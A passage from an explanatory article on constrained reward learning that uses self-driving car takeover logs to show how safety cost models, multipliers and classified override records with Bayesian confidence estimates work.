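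With the constraint, the company chooses how much danger to accept, and training finds the weight. Of the two hypothetical cars turning across traffic, the cautious one has 10 takeovers from impatience per 100 turns, and the assertive one has 4 that prevent a collision. Suppose the company can mix the two styles and allows at most 0.5 near-collisions per 100 turns. The car could then drive assertively in 0.5/4 = 12.5% of turns, which would reduce impatient takeovers from 10 to 8.75 per 100. The multiplier would settle at 10/4 = 2.5, the relative weight at which the two cars were equally good.

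But the constraint covers only the danger that the log records. If drivers notice half of the dangerous turns, a limit of 0.5 really allows 1. The limit also applies to an average, so many very safe answers can offset a few terrible ones. False safety labels also do more damage than before. If impatient drivers choose Critical, the cost model may learn that waiting for a gap is dangerous, and the constraint will push the car towards smaller gaps.

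Later work dealt with some practical problems. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji et al., 2024) is a dataset that also grades harmful answers as minor, moderate or severe, which helps when a simple count would treat a rude remark and a fatal dose alike. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang et al., 2024) calculates the multiplier before training the chatbot instead of repeatedly adjusting both.

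Override logs have four classes, so two models aren't quite enough. Safety corrections could train the cost model, and error corrections could train the reward for doing the task properly. Preference overrides are often better for adjusting one person's settings. Convenience overrides could help a system decide when to make suggestions or ask questions, but they shouldn't count as evidence that the system's work was bad.

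### Overrides with more than one reason

Some overrides belong to two classes, and separate models can use both. Suppose a driver brakes hard to avoid a cyclist and spills a passenger's coffee. The driver's action is safer than the car's plan but less comfortable. This override can provide one pair for the cost model that ranks the driver's action higher, and another for the reward model that ranks the car's smoother plan higher. A single preference pair could record only one of these judgments.

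The log should store separate probabilities for safety, preference and convenience, which don't have to add up to 100%. If a driver takes over because a gap feels dangerous and because they are in a hurry, safety and convenience could both have a high probability. The log should still count this as one takeover, or people with several motives would have more influence than everyone else.

### A log entry that keeps the evidence apart

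A hypothetical entry for the driver who saw the cyclist could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Situation | Main road, 45 mph, 25 metres behind another vehicle |
| Car's plan | Keep the same speed |
| Action | Driver brakes at 08:14:07, and the automation switches off 0.08 seconds later |
| Observed outcome | Car slows to 30 mph, no contact |
| Simulated outcome without the override | No contact, but the sensor data doesn't include the cyclist |
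| Stated reason | Critical, chosen from a menu 25 seconds later |
| Inferred reason | Safety correction, because the video shows a cyclist about to swerve out |
| Source of the inference | Reviewer who hadn't seen the stated reason |
| Confidence | 94% that this was a safety correction |

The confidence comes from combining two pieces of evidence. In the Tesla example, a Critical tag is right about 47% of the time. Suppose audits show that reviewers identify a hazard in 90% of critical takeovers and wrongly see one in 5% of the others. Then

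P(safety correction) = (0.47 × 0.90)/(0.47 × 0.90 + 0.53 × 0.05) ≈ 94%

This calculation assumes that the driver and the reviewer make their mistakes independently. A reviewer who knows that the driver chose Critical might look harder for a hazard and report one that wasn't there. Reviewers should therefore watch the video before they see the stated reason.

Separate fields let the company record the driver's tag, the reviewer's judgment and the harmless outcome of the replay, where a single field for the reason would force it to choose one. The engineers who work on the sensors can then search for takeovers where the video shows a hazard and the replay doesn't. If someone later adds the cyclist to the simulation and reruns it, they should store the new result beside the old one, so that anyone who trained a model on the earlier entry can see what changed.
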